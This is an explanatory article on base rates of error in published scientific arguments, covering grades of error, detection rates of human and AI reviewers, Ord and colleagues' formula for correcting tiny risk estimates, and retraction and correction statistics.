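# Base rates of error in published scientific arguments and calculations

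## What counts as an error in a published argument

The base rate of error in published science is the share of published arguments, calculations or findings that contain a given kind of mistake. These rates matter to anyone who must rely on an argument they cannot check. They matter most when the argument concerns a very rare and very large disaster, because even a small chance of a mistake may be far larger than the calculated probability of the disaster.

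Suppose a group of experts publishes a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that it would be naïve to adopt this figure as it stands, because it is the probability of the disaster if the experts' argument is sound. The experts can allow for a mistake in one part of the argument, for instance by deriving the same result in two ways, but they cannot fully allow for a mistake in the argument as a whole. The chance of such a mistake may well exceed one in a billion, since many of a billion seemingly watertight arguments would have hidden flaws.

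The reader cannot tell by rereading the report how likely it is to contain a hidden flaw, so they have to look at how often other arguments have turned out to be flawed. A base rate is the share of comparable cases in which something happens, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The comparable cases are called the reference class. For example, a motor insurer who knows only a customer's age starts from the accident rate of drivers of that age.

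Choosing the reference class is often the hard part. The one-in-a-billion report can be classed as physics or engineering, as a safety assessment, or as a long calculation, and each class has a different error record. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they used data on hospital staff calculating drug doses, who also try hard to get a life-or-death number right. They guessed that risk analysts probably do better, though not by many orders of magnitude. They also cautioned that error rates may differ between branches of science, with the hard sciences perhaps less prone to error than the applied ones.

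### Four grades of error

Error statistics often mix four events that differ greatly in importance. A hypothetical calculation can illustrate all four. A tank of poisonous gas stands beside a city, and the gas escapes only if three safety valves fail in the same year. Each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. The engineers multiply the three probabilities and report that the annual probability of a leak is one in a billion.

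Suppose first that a table in the engineers' report mistypes the second valve's failure rate as 1 in 100, but the engineers used the correct rate, 1 in 1,000, when they multiplied. This error is harmless because anyone can correct it without changing the conclusion.

A repairable gap is a more serious error. Multiplying the three rates is valid only if the valves fail independently, and the engineers never argued that they do. When a reader objects, the engineers produce records of separate manufacturers, power supplies and maintenance crews. This evidence completes the argument without changing the result.

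If all three valves depend on one control cable, and nobody has ever measured how often such cables break, then multiplying the valves' failure probabilities is invalid and no known fact can fix the calculation. This is an argument failure, a flaw serious enough that the conclusion no longer follows. One in a billion could still be about right if the cable is almost unbreakable, but the report no longer gives any reason to think so.

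Finally, tests show that the cable breaks about once in 10,000 years and disables all three valves when it does. The annual probability is therefore at least 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the published figure. The report contains a false result, even though the gas will still very probably stay in the tank this year.

Real papers contain all four. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a program built on the language model GPT-5 to search 2,500 published machine-learning papers for objective mistakes, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. One robotics paper gave a number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which is a slip. A proof in another paper omitted an absolute-value sign and stated an equality where only an inequality holds; correcting two formulas made the proof valid. A paper on optimal control relied on a ratio of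 two probability distributions that does not exist when one of them puts all its weight on a single point, and this error left three of the paper's four main theoretical results unsupported.

The false result came from a paper on graph neural networks, which are programs that compute on points joined by links. The paper claimed to prove that, under certain conditions, its method never gives two different graphs the same output. A human checker refuted the theorem with two graphs of two unconnected points each. The points carry the numbers 0 and 2 in one graph, and 1 and 3 in the other. The theorem's conditions allow a processing step that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Because the final output pools the numbers from before and after that step, both graphs yield the collection 0, 1, 2 and 3.

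In mathematics, any proof of a false theorem must contain an error, but a theorem is often true even when its published proof is faulty. In empirical research, a false result does not imply that anyone made a mistake, because a careful study can draw an unlucky sample.

### Detected and true error rates

Nobody can count errors that nobody has found. Published rates are therefore detected rates, and they relate to the true rate in a simple way:

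detected rate = true rate × chance of detection

Suppose the argument fails in 5% of 100,000 papers, or 5,000. If each failure has a 2% chance of being detected, readers find 100, and the detected rate is 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the true rate. The detected rate is only a lower limit on the true rate unless the chance of detection is known. A detected rate of 0.1% fits a true rate of 0.5% if checkers find one failure in five, and a true rate of 10% if they find one in a hundred.

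Researchers measure the chance of detecting an error by planting known errors in papers and counting how many a checker finds. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal*. Its organisers put nine major errors into each of three articles and sent them to more than 600 reviewers, who found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in such controlled trials caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses, and training helped little.

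Automated checkers vary far more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The same papers would have appeared to contain more than twice as many errors if checked by the best system rather than the worst. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, found an even wider spread after planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. One system that could write and run its own code caught 91% of the numerical errors in those papers but only 27% of the misreported citations, and almost every system did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones. A count of detected errors will therefore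 overrepresent the kinds that the detector finds easily.

As a remedy, Litvak considers scaling up the count of each kind of error separately, for example multiplying it by ten if checkers catch 10% of that kind. The method fails for errors that no checker catches, because multiplying zero still gives zero. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that a reader needed. This is a problem for risk estimates, which can also contain omissions, such as the shared cable in the tank example.

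The simple equation also assumes that every reported error is genuine. Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of their program's reports by hand and found that 263 (83%) were genuine. In a separate test, the program found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Adjusting its average of 4.66 reported mistakes per paper for false reports (multiplying by 0.83) and missed mistakes (dividing by 0.60) gives about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the hand check covered only papers in which the program had reported a potentially serious mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

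*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports a computer scan of more than 65,000 mathematics papers. The reported error rates ranged from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, both from partial samples. Without knowing how often the program missed errors or raised false alarms in each field, a reader cannot tell whether error rates really differ between the fields or only the program's accuracy does.

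### What each form of checking tests

In peer review, a few specialists read a manuscript before publication and judge whether its methods and reasoning are sound. They seldom repeat the calculations or collect new data. A good reviewer of the tank report might ask about independence, but would probably never learn of the cable if the engineers had left it out.

*Retractions in scientific publishing* (Cafolla, 2025), an article for the publisher Elsevier, distinguishes errata, which correct the publisher's mistakes, from corrigenda, which correct the authors' mistakes. Many people call both errata. Under *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a correction is enough even for a miscalculation that runs through a whole article, as long as the direction and implications of the results stay the same. Counts of corrections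 therefore consist largely of slips and repairable gaps.

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose definition *Amending the Scientific Record* quotes, reserves it for papers so seriously flawed that readers cannot rely on the findings. This is close to argument failure, but some papers with failed arguments are not retracted, and editors also retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication and other misconduct, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out. A plagiarised conclusion may still be correct. Partly for this reason, it helps to separate whether a paper is reliable from whether its authors are guilty of misconduct, as the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends.

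Many failed arguments never lead to a retraction. Someone has to notice the flaw first, so Ord and colleagues treat a field's retraction rate as a lower limit on its rate of serious flaws. ICMJE also allows editors to take no action on old papers, for example those more than ten years old, when the authors or the data are no longer available. It does not count evolving science as error, so a paper that relied on the accepted theory of its day needs no correction or retraction when that theory is overturned.

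Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding holds. It tests the result but largely bypasses the argument. A failed replication does not show where the original reasoning went wrong, and a successful one can support a result that the original paper argued for badly. Engineers could retest the valves, but they could not confirm a one-in-a-billion risk estimate by watching the tank, because that would take far too long. People who assess such risks therefore depend on argument.

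Mathematicians formalise a statement or proof by rewriting it in a language in which a computer can check every step. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects cases of mistaken proofs, says that formalisation sometimes reveals problems in accepted results. The computer checks only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the engineers entered the independence of the valves as a premise, the computer would accept their multiplication regardless of the cable.

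### Which error matters for a risk estimate

For a reader of the report that gives a one-in-a-billion risk, an error counts if it makes the argument fail. Slips don't change the number, and neither do gaps that someone has since filled. Counting only false results would be too narrow, because a failed argument gives the reader no grounds for believing its number, even if the number turns out to be right. Ord and colleagues therefore correct a risk estimate using the probability that the argument fails and the probability of catastrophe if it does.

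The chance of an error and the chance of a catastrophe given that error must refer to the same kind of error. Suppose that 10% of comparable arguments fail, and that a fifth of the failed ones, 2% of the total, also have a badly wrong number. Suppose also that the catastrophe happens in one in 1,000 of the cases with a badly wrong number and practically never in the others. Hidden flaws then add 2% × 1/1,000, or one in 50,000, to the probability of catastrophe. A reader who multiplies one in 1,000 by the 10% gets one in 10,000, which is five times too high.

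The gap between the rate of flawed arguments and the rate of false conclusions depends on the field. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* finds that in mathematics, flawed proofs of true claims are much more common than false claims, whereas in psychology, bad methods have usually led to bad results. The essay describes its evidence on mathematics as anecdotal. If the pattern is real, the same rate of flawed arguments would imply far fewer false conclusions in mathematics than in psychology.

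In the machine-learning survey, the reported error rate depends heavily on the definition of an error. Bianchi and colleagues report at least one flagged mistake in 99.2% of their papers, but the share falls to between 24% and 36%, depending on the conference or journal, when they count only potentially substantive mistakes. Even this narrower category includes mistakes that don't invalidate a paper's argument, because it covers anything that might seriously confuse a reader, such as a dataset described as 100 times its real size. The category's boundary is also uncertain. Of the 263 mistakes confirmed by hand, the human checkers classified 86 as substantive and the program classified 76, but only 62 were in both groups.

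## How a chance of argument failure changes a risk estimate

The correction that Ord and colleagues propose follows from the basic rules of probability. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, and write ¬A ("not A") for argument failure. If the catastrophe happens, the argument about it was either sound or unsound, so these two cases make up the whole probability:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

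The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. If P(X|A) stands for the probability of X given A, the sum becomes:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. The reader has to estimate P(¬A), the chance that the argument fails, and P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if it does. P(A) is then 1 − P(¬A).

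In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and if it fails, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Among a million such reports, each about a different danger, about 1,000 would rest on failed arguments, and those would account for one catastrophe on average. The other 999,000 would add an average of about 0.001 catastrophes. The overall risk is therefore 1.001 in a million, roughly 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

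Lowering the report's own figure hardly changes the total. If the analysts refined their estimate to one in a trillion but the argument were no more reliable, the total would fall only from 1.001 to 1.000001 in a million. If they called the catastrophe impossible, so that P(X|A) = 0, the total would still be one in a million. Both of the reader's inputs are illustrative. Ord and colleagues consider the first, a one in 1,000 chance that the argument fails, optimistic because they estimate a higher failure rate from retraction data.

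Cook (2010), in *probability a number is prime*, describes the same problem in everyday computing. A computer can test whether a 200-digit number is prime using a method with a tiny chance of error, say less than one in 10^50. Cook doubts that anyone should believe such a figure, since a bug in the program or a fault in the hardware is far more likely.

### Why extreme estimates change most

Subtracting the report's figure from both sides of the formula shows how far the correction moves it:

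P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The difference in the square brackets cannot exceed 1, so the estimate never moves by more than the chance of argument failure. If one argument in 1,000 fails, no estimate moves by more than a tenth of a percentage point. A change of that size hardly matters for a 10% risk, but it can multiply a one-in-a-billion risk many times over. The table applies the formula to five reports, with both of the reader's inputs kept at one in 1,000.

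| Probability of catastrophe in the report | Corrected probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million | about 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million | about twice as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 10% | 9.99% | slightly lower |
| 99.9999999% | 99.9% | chance of escape rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 1,000 |

The correction moves an estimate towards P(X|¬A), whether the estimate starts below or above it. An estimate that a catastrophe is virtually certain therefore needs the same correction as an estimate that it is virtually impossible. Ord and colleagues note this symmetry, but concentrate on very low estimates because they are studying arguments that an event is very unlikely.

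It is hard to see from percentages how extreme the last row is. *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, recommends using the logarithm of the odds, measured in decibels. A probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels, and evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 adds 20. On this scale, one in a billion is −90 and 99.9999999% is +90, equally far from even odds. The correction moves the first up to −60 and the second down to +30, but shifts the 10% estimate by less than a hundredth of a decibel. The high estimate moves further because the table assumes that catastrophe is unlikely if the argument has failed.

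The change is still small in absolute terms, and whether it deserves attention depends on the stakes. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues would not make the same adjustment for a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

P(¬A) is easier to estimate in pieces, so Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the background science, including the field's accepted research practice. The model applies that science to the case, and the calculations derive a number from the model. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, an astronomer starts with Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model by specifying the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies and deciding whether to ignore the asteroid's inner structure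 or the pull of other planets. The last step is to calculate the chance of impact. In the gas tank example, the shared cable was a model failure, because the engineers multiplied correctly but left the cable out of their description of the tank.

A theory or model need only be adequate, meaning it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons. A climate model that gives only global temperatures may be adequate for some questions, but estimating how warming will affect people's lives requires local temperatures and rainfall.

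An argument is sound if the theory is adequate (T), the model is adequate (M) and the calculations are correct (C). The probability of all three is exactly:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C|M,T)

Ord and colleagues then assume that whether a calculation is correct does not depend on whether its premises are adequate, which simplifies the last factor:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations have a 99.5% chance of being correct. The argument then has a 98.4% chance of being sound, and most of the remaining 1.6% comes from the chance that the model is inadequate. Checking the arithmetic again could remove at most about half a percentage point.

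Risk analysts more often distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, from model uncertainty, which is doubt about the choice of model. In the threefold division, errors in the parameters count as part of the model. Ord and colleagues find the two-way distinction too crude, because it omits wrong calculations, failures of the background theory and mistakes that nobody has noticed. If an analyst's program confuses metres with feet, every run of the asteroid calculation is wrong, even if the runs cover every plausible mass and speed and several models of the solar system. For the same reason, choosing the most pessimistic inputs does not protect a risk estimate against argument failure.

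The independence assumption holds logically, since a correct calculation can start from bad premises. It holds less well for how often errors occur, because a careless team is more likely to get both the model and the calculation wrong. Suppose one team in ten is careless and gets each of them wrong 20% of the time, while the other teams get each wrong 1% of the time. Multiplying the average success rates gives a 5.7% chance that at least one is wrong, but the true chance is 5.4%. In this example the assumption makes arguments look slightly less reliable than they are, and the error is small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

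Theory and model depend on each other more closely. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and how it conducts heat, without knowing that radioactive decay produces additional heat. A physicist who ignored radioactivity today would be using a bad model, but in Kelvin's day the gap was in the theory. Ord and colleagues conclude from this case that whether a model is adequate depends on whether its theory is. The formula therefore has to keep P(M|T) instead of using a general success rate for models.

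### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues accept that when the argument behind an arbitrary estimate is in doubt, the true probability could as easily be lower as higher. But when the estimate is below one in a billion, practically any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher than the report's figure.

That reply leaves open how much higher the value is. Schneier (2009) posted the paper's abstract on his blog in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, and a reader called Randall replied with an analogy. If he published a proof that no pink unicorn would impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he would not face a 0.01% risk of impalement. The formula also gives a far lower risk, because it multiplies the 0.01% by the chance of impalement if the proof is flawed, which is minute because nobody has ever seen a unicorn. Randall's objection applies only if the method is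 used carelessly, by treating every failed safety argument as a disaster. Another reader, corvi42, pointed out that a flaw leaves the danger as small as before only if all the reasonable alternative theories also give it a tiny probability, and that nobody can know this without examining them.

Other readers of Schneier's blog doubted that anyone could fill in the formula at all. Carlo Graziani compared it to the Drake equation, a chain of mostly guessed factors for the number of alien civilisations, and called the answers uninformative. He would trust such reasoning about earthquakes or meteors, for which there are data, but not about events that only speculative physics suggests. Ord and colleagues concede that both inputs are very hard to estimate, and use the formula to ask what a person would have to believe in order to accept the risk. Because the first term cannot be negative:

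P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill a billion people and that society accepts at most 100 expected deaths. The product on the right must then stay below one in ten million. If one argument in 1,000 fails, P(X|¬A) must stay below one in 10,000. The calculation shows that anyone who calls the risk acceptable needs a reason to think P(X|¬A) is that low. It does not measure the risk, so Graziani's complaint is right to that extent.

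A reader called JP objected that average error rates are unfair to heavily scrutinised work, such as the safety papers on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Such scrutiny is a good reason to choose a lower P(¬A) for these papers, but not to set it at zero.

No argument can rule out its own failure, so some doubt about safety will always remain, but Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Independence matters far more between arguments than it did between model and calculation. If both arguments rely on a theory that has a one in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, or 100 times the chance for independent arguments.

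Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every action that cannot be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. In *Better safe than sorry*, Aaronson jokingly applied the same symmetry to the collider. He demanded that physicists start it as soon as possible and keep it running until someone proved it safe to turn off, because aliens might visit next year and find that humans had not yet produced a Higgs boson.

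Symmetry is harder to invoke once someone names a mechanism, but anyone can invent a mechanism. In a parody, also on Schneier's blog, Rob Adams proposed that all matter is most stable in the form of a pencil, or "pencilet", and that a pencil dropped fast enough would convert the universe. He gave the physicists' case against pencilets a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets a 10% chance of being real in that case, which makes the total risk one in 100,000. Adams put the expected deaths in the millions, although his figures give 60,000 for six billion people. The parody depends on the 10%, which is far too high, because even if the physicists' reasoning did contain a flaw, almost any other account of matter would still be more likely than pencilets. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, objects to people who cite unspecified dangers to promote a course of action such as closing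 colliders. The formula doesn't support them either, because it yields a substantial risk only if P(X|¬A) is substantial, and establishing that takes evidence about the particular danger.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate from their example becomes:

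0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7

This is still about 100 times the report's figure. With 99% doubt, it would be about 11 times that figure. The formula is a theorem, so the doubt can only be about how people apply it, especially which values they put in.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Writers on reasoning had made a similar point without the formula. De Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, recounts that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could be 99.99% confident even of a statement like "53 is a prime number". That confidence is justified only if a person could make 10,000 independent statements of that sort and be wrong about once, and Yudkowsky expected people to be wrong more often. De Blanc also describes a 2006 online chat in which one participant was completely sure that 7 is prime and agreed to lose $100 if it was not. He accepted the same bet on a series of larger numbers,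 turned down 27, 33, 39 and 49, and then accepted 51, which is not prime because it equals 3 × 17.

Chris Hallquist replied in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no greater than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so only 2, 3, 5 and 7 need checking. None of them divides 53, so 53 is prime. Hallquist thinks the man in the chat lost because he grew careless, and that he would have noticed he was less sure of 51 than of 7 if he had stopped to ask himself.

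Hallquist is right to be very confident that 53 is prime, because many people have checked it independently. Someone who finds 1,159 in a single list of primes has much weaker grounds for believing it is prime, and would be wrong, because 1,159 is 19 × 61. People can be very confident in a claim, but they need a separate reason each time.

Scott Alexander's LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010) gave this distinction its names. Confidence inside an argument, P(X|A), is the probability the argument gives, and confidence outside it, P(X), is the probability after allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed.

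Earlier that year, *Advancing Certainty*, by the LessWrong contributor komponisto, had attacked the habit of toning down confident estimates. It quotes Yudkowsky's admission that he could not make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto finds this image misleading, because anyone who made a million statements would make mistakes from exhaustion. He prefers to imagine a computer that contains the person's whole model of the world and produces a million probabilities in a few seconds. This removes fatigue, but an error in the model or the program could still distort many of the probabilities at once.

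The discussion under the post turned to lotteries. If nobody can be more than 99.9999% sure of anything, a ticket has at least a one in a million chance of winning. Buying one would then seem wise if the jackpot were far more than a million times the ticket price, even if the real odds were one in 100 million. One commenter answered with Ord and colleagues' formula. He put the chance that his calculation was wrong between one in 1,000 and one in ten. If it was wrong, he put the chance that the lottery was a good bet at no higher than one in 10,000, because a mistake in his arithmetic would be no evidence that tickets are worth buying.

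Another commenter, Drahflow, proposed that a person who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should never assign a probability below one in 100,000. The lottery also refutes this rule, which would hold only if every error meant that the improbable event happened. The lower limit is P(¬A) × P(X|¬A), which for a lottery ticket can be far below the error rate.

*Advancing Certainty* also argues that anyone who thinks a model may be wrong needs a reason beyond the fact that science has been wrong before. According to komponisto, scientists can find Kelvin's mistakes and avoid repeating them, which makes his failures much weaker evidence about their own predictions. This argument bears on all base rates of error, and it is fair to ask that the reference class match current practice. But correcting a known mistake does not reveal how many unknown ones remain, and the error record of recent work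 is better evidence on that.

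## What retractions and corrections reveal about hidden errors

Retractions are the broadest record of failed papers, since they come from nearly every field and publisher. Ord and colleagues relied on them in judging that more than one argument in 1,000 fails. The raw retraction rate is much lower. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) searched a database of more than 107 million articles and conference papers from 1992 to 2021 and found that about 31,000, or 0.03%, were marked as retracted.

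The rate behind that average doubled every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for papers published in 2021. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) used Web of Science, a more selective index, and found over 49,000 retractions among nearly 42 million papers from 2000 to 2024, or 0.12%. The Retraction Watch Database, the most complete public list, held over 63,000 retractions in January 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). Totals vary with the database. Zhou and colleagues counted more than 9,000 retraction notices in 2025, whereas RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* counted 6,844.

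### Delay and inaction

Retraction rates for recent years are always incomplete, because journals take a long time to retract papers. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, examined all 2,047 articles that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in May 2012. Retraction took 33 months on average. The average was 26 months for honest errors and 47 for proven fraud, which took longer partly because fraud investigations are lengthy. A few cases take decades. In 2026 Retraction Watch reported that an Elsevier journal had removed two 42-year-old papers on cesium as a cancer treatment.

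The retraction rate for a given year's papers can grow considerably after publication. For papers published in 2022, *Nature* put the rate above 0.2% in December 2023, as Medical Brief reported. Two years later, Zhou and colleagues found a rate of 0.43%, although some of the difference may come from the choice of journals.

Journals also leave many reported problems uncorrected. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, cites a study of more than 17,000 papers that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Only 21.5% of them had received a correction. The retraction rate therefore understates the true error rate, because readers miss some flaws and journals do not act on all the flaws that readers find.

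*Retractions in the research literature* (Nath, Marcus and Druss, 2006) found that at least one of the original authors helped write 90% of the retractions for mistakes, compared with 35% of those for misconduct. So if authors don't recognise or admit a mistake, it may well stay in the literature.

### Estimating how many papers should be retracted

Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007), in *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, tried to estimate, from the number of papers retracted, how many should have been. They started with 596 retractions among 9,398,715 biomedical articles, or about one in 16,000.

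Prestigious journals retract a larger share of their papers than other journals do. This could be because their papers are worse or because more people check them, and Cokol and colleagues built a statistical model that allows for both. One of its parameters, β, measures how strongly the chance of detecting a flaw rises with a journal's prestige. They estimated β at about 1, which means that scrutiny rises strongly with prestige. If so, less prestigious journals would have many undetected flaws.

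Retraction counts alone cannot show what fraction of flawed articles is detected, because the same counts fit either few flaws and good detection or many flaws and poor detection. If 10% of flawed articles in the top journals are detected, more than 100,000 of the 9.4 million articles studied, or about 1%, should have been retracted. If all of them are detected, the estimate falls to about 10,000, or 0.1%.

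Ord and colleagues quote this range of 0.1% to 1% as the retraction rate that would result if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Equal scrutiny accounts only for the lower end, which is 16 times the raw rate. The upper end also assumes that the top journals miss nine in ten flawed papers.

Nath and colleagues' data give some support to the idea that closer scrutiny leads to more retractions. The 100 most cited journals published 4.2% of all articles, but more than 11 times that share of the articles retracted for mistakes and eight times that share of those retracted for misconduct. Nath and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that journals such as *Science* and *Nature* publish shoddy work, and suggested that these journals' readers find more errors. They conceded that complex studies may also contain more errors. If the same multiples applied to all journals, the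 retraction rate would be only about 0.04%, so even Cokol and colleagues' figure of 0.1% depends on their model as well as on the data.

Brembs (2015), in *Are more retractions due to more scrutiny?*, considers the effect of scrutiny on retractions negligible. Journal rank explains almost 80% of the variation in retractions but only about 20% of the variation in citations, and he would expect the opposite if a large readership caused the retractions. He also cites studies in which the methods in top journals were no better than elsewhere, and sometimes worse. The comparison with citations is weak, because researchers can cite a paper without checking it.

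Fang and colleagues offer a more direct test of whether top journals retract more papers because readers check them more closely. Closer checking should also find flaws sooner, but a journal's prestige was unrelated to how quickly papers were retracted for error, and only slightly related to how quickly they were retracted for fraud. Fang and colleagues doubt that scrutiny alone explains the higher retraction rate, and suspect that the rewards of publishing in a famous journal encourage haste and fraud. If they are right, papers in top journals are worse than average, and applying those journals' retraction rate to other journals overestimates how many papers there deserve retraction.

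An audit of duplicated images avoids this problem because the inspectors looked at the papers themselves. They found a problematic image in 3.8% of biomedical papers, and in a smaller sample, about 10.6% of the papers with such an image warranted retraction. From these rates, Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018) estimates that 0.4% of papers should be retracted, or about 35,000 of the 8.8 million published from 2009 to 2016. The statistical uncertainty runs from about 0.07% to 1%, close to Cokol and colleagues' range, but the audit covers only one kind of flaw. Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?* reports that the Retraction Watch team used surveys in which scientists admitted to misconduct to informally estimate that one paper in 50 ought to be retracted for error or on ethical grounds.

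### Honest errors, misconduct and paper mills

All of these estimates mix faulty reasoning with misconduct. Ord and colleagues set deliberate fraud aside and justified using retraction data by citing Nath and colleagues, who found that 62% of retractions resulted from unintentional errors. That study classified 395 retractions from 1982 to 2002, of which 244 were for mistakes, 107 for misconduct and 44 for unclear reasons. In one case, researchers reported that ecstasy damaged the brains of primates, but later discovered that a mislabelled bottle had contained methamphetamine.

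Fang and colleagues found almost the opposite. They attributed only 21.3% of the 2,047 retractions they studied to error and 67.4% to misconduct, which consisted of fraud or suspected fraud (43.4%), duplicate publication (14.2%) and plagiarism (9.8%).

Several differences between the studies explain the gap. Nath and colleagues relied on the published notices, which are often vague or written by the authors at fault. Fang and colleagues also read investigation reports and news stories, which changed the apparent cause in 158 cases. One notice attributed the retraction to flawed experiments and analysis, but a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication and falsification. The two groups also defined misconduct differently, and Nath and colleagues did not include duplicate publication. Finally, retractions for plagiarism and duplication became common only after 2005, by which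 time the earlier study had ended.

More recent samples resemble the later study. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found misconduct in 75.3% of 381 retracted papers and data errors without misconduct in 14.9%. *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* found misconduct in 63.0% and honest error in 21.5%.

This weakens the case for treating one in 1,000 as an optimistic failure rate. Cokol and colleagues' range shrinks to 0.06% to 0.6% if 62% of the papers that deserve retraction contain honest errors, and to 0.02% to 0.2% if 21.3% do. One in 1,000 is near the middle of the second range. Both adjustments assume that errors make up the same share of undetected flaws as of detected ones, which nobody has shown. Some honest errors, like the mislabelled bottle, are laboratory mistakes with no close equivalent in a theoretical risk calculation.

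Paper mills, organisations that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers, have since distorted the figures much further. Zhou and colleagues link the recent surge in retractions mainly to such organised fraud, including fake peer review. Publishers often retract hundreds or thousands of papers at once after uncovering a scheme. Hindawi, a branch of the publisher Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 in 2023.

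*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 per 10,000 at Hindawi. Hindawi and the engineering society IEEE together issued almost half of the retractions. At the computing society ACM, 98.3% of the 354 retractions were related to a single incident.

Differences between fields are just as hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found a retraction rate of 0.035% in physics, 0.34% in electrical engineering and computer science, and about 9% in human-computer interaction. Their figures imply a rate of about 35% in AI-enhanced learning, a speciality of human-computer interaction. Rates as high as the last two point to mass fraud and mass detection, and they are little help in estimating how often an honest researcher in these fields reasons badly. The lower rate in physics is therefore weak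 support for Ord and colleagues' suggestion that the hard sciences make fewer errors.

For the same reason, the growth in retractions does not show that scientific reasoning is getting worse. In Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013), Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, attributes the growth to journals' greater willingness to retract. Fang agrees that journals have become more willing, but thinks misconduct may have increased too.

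### What corrections add

Corrections are far more common than retractions. Nath and colleagues counted 2,772 errata in their study period, seven times the number of retractions. Searches of individual journals suggest that corrections are much more common than even this ratio implies. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* cites surveys that found errata for 4% of articles in oncology journals, 4% in general medicine and cardiology journals, and just under 2% in imaging journals. Just under one in five of the clinical trial reports in its own sample had errata.

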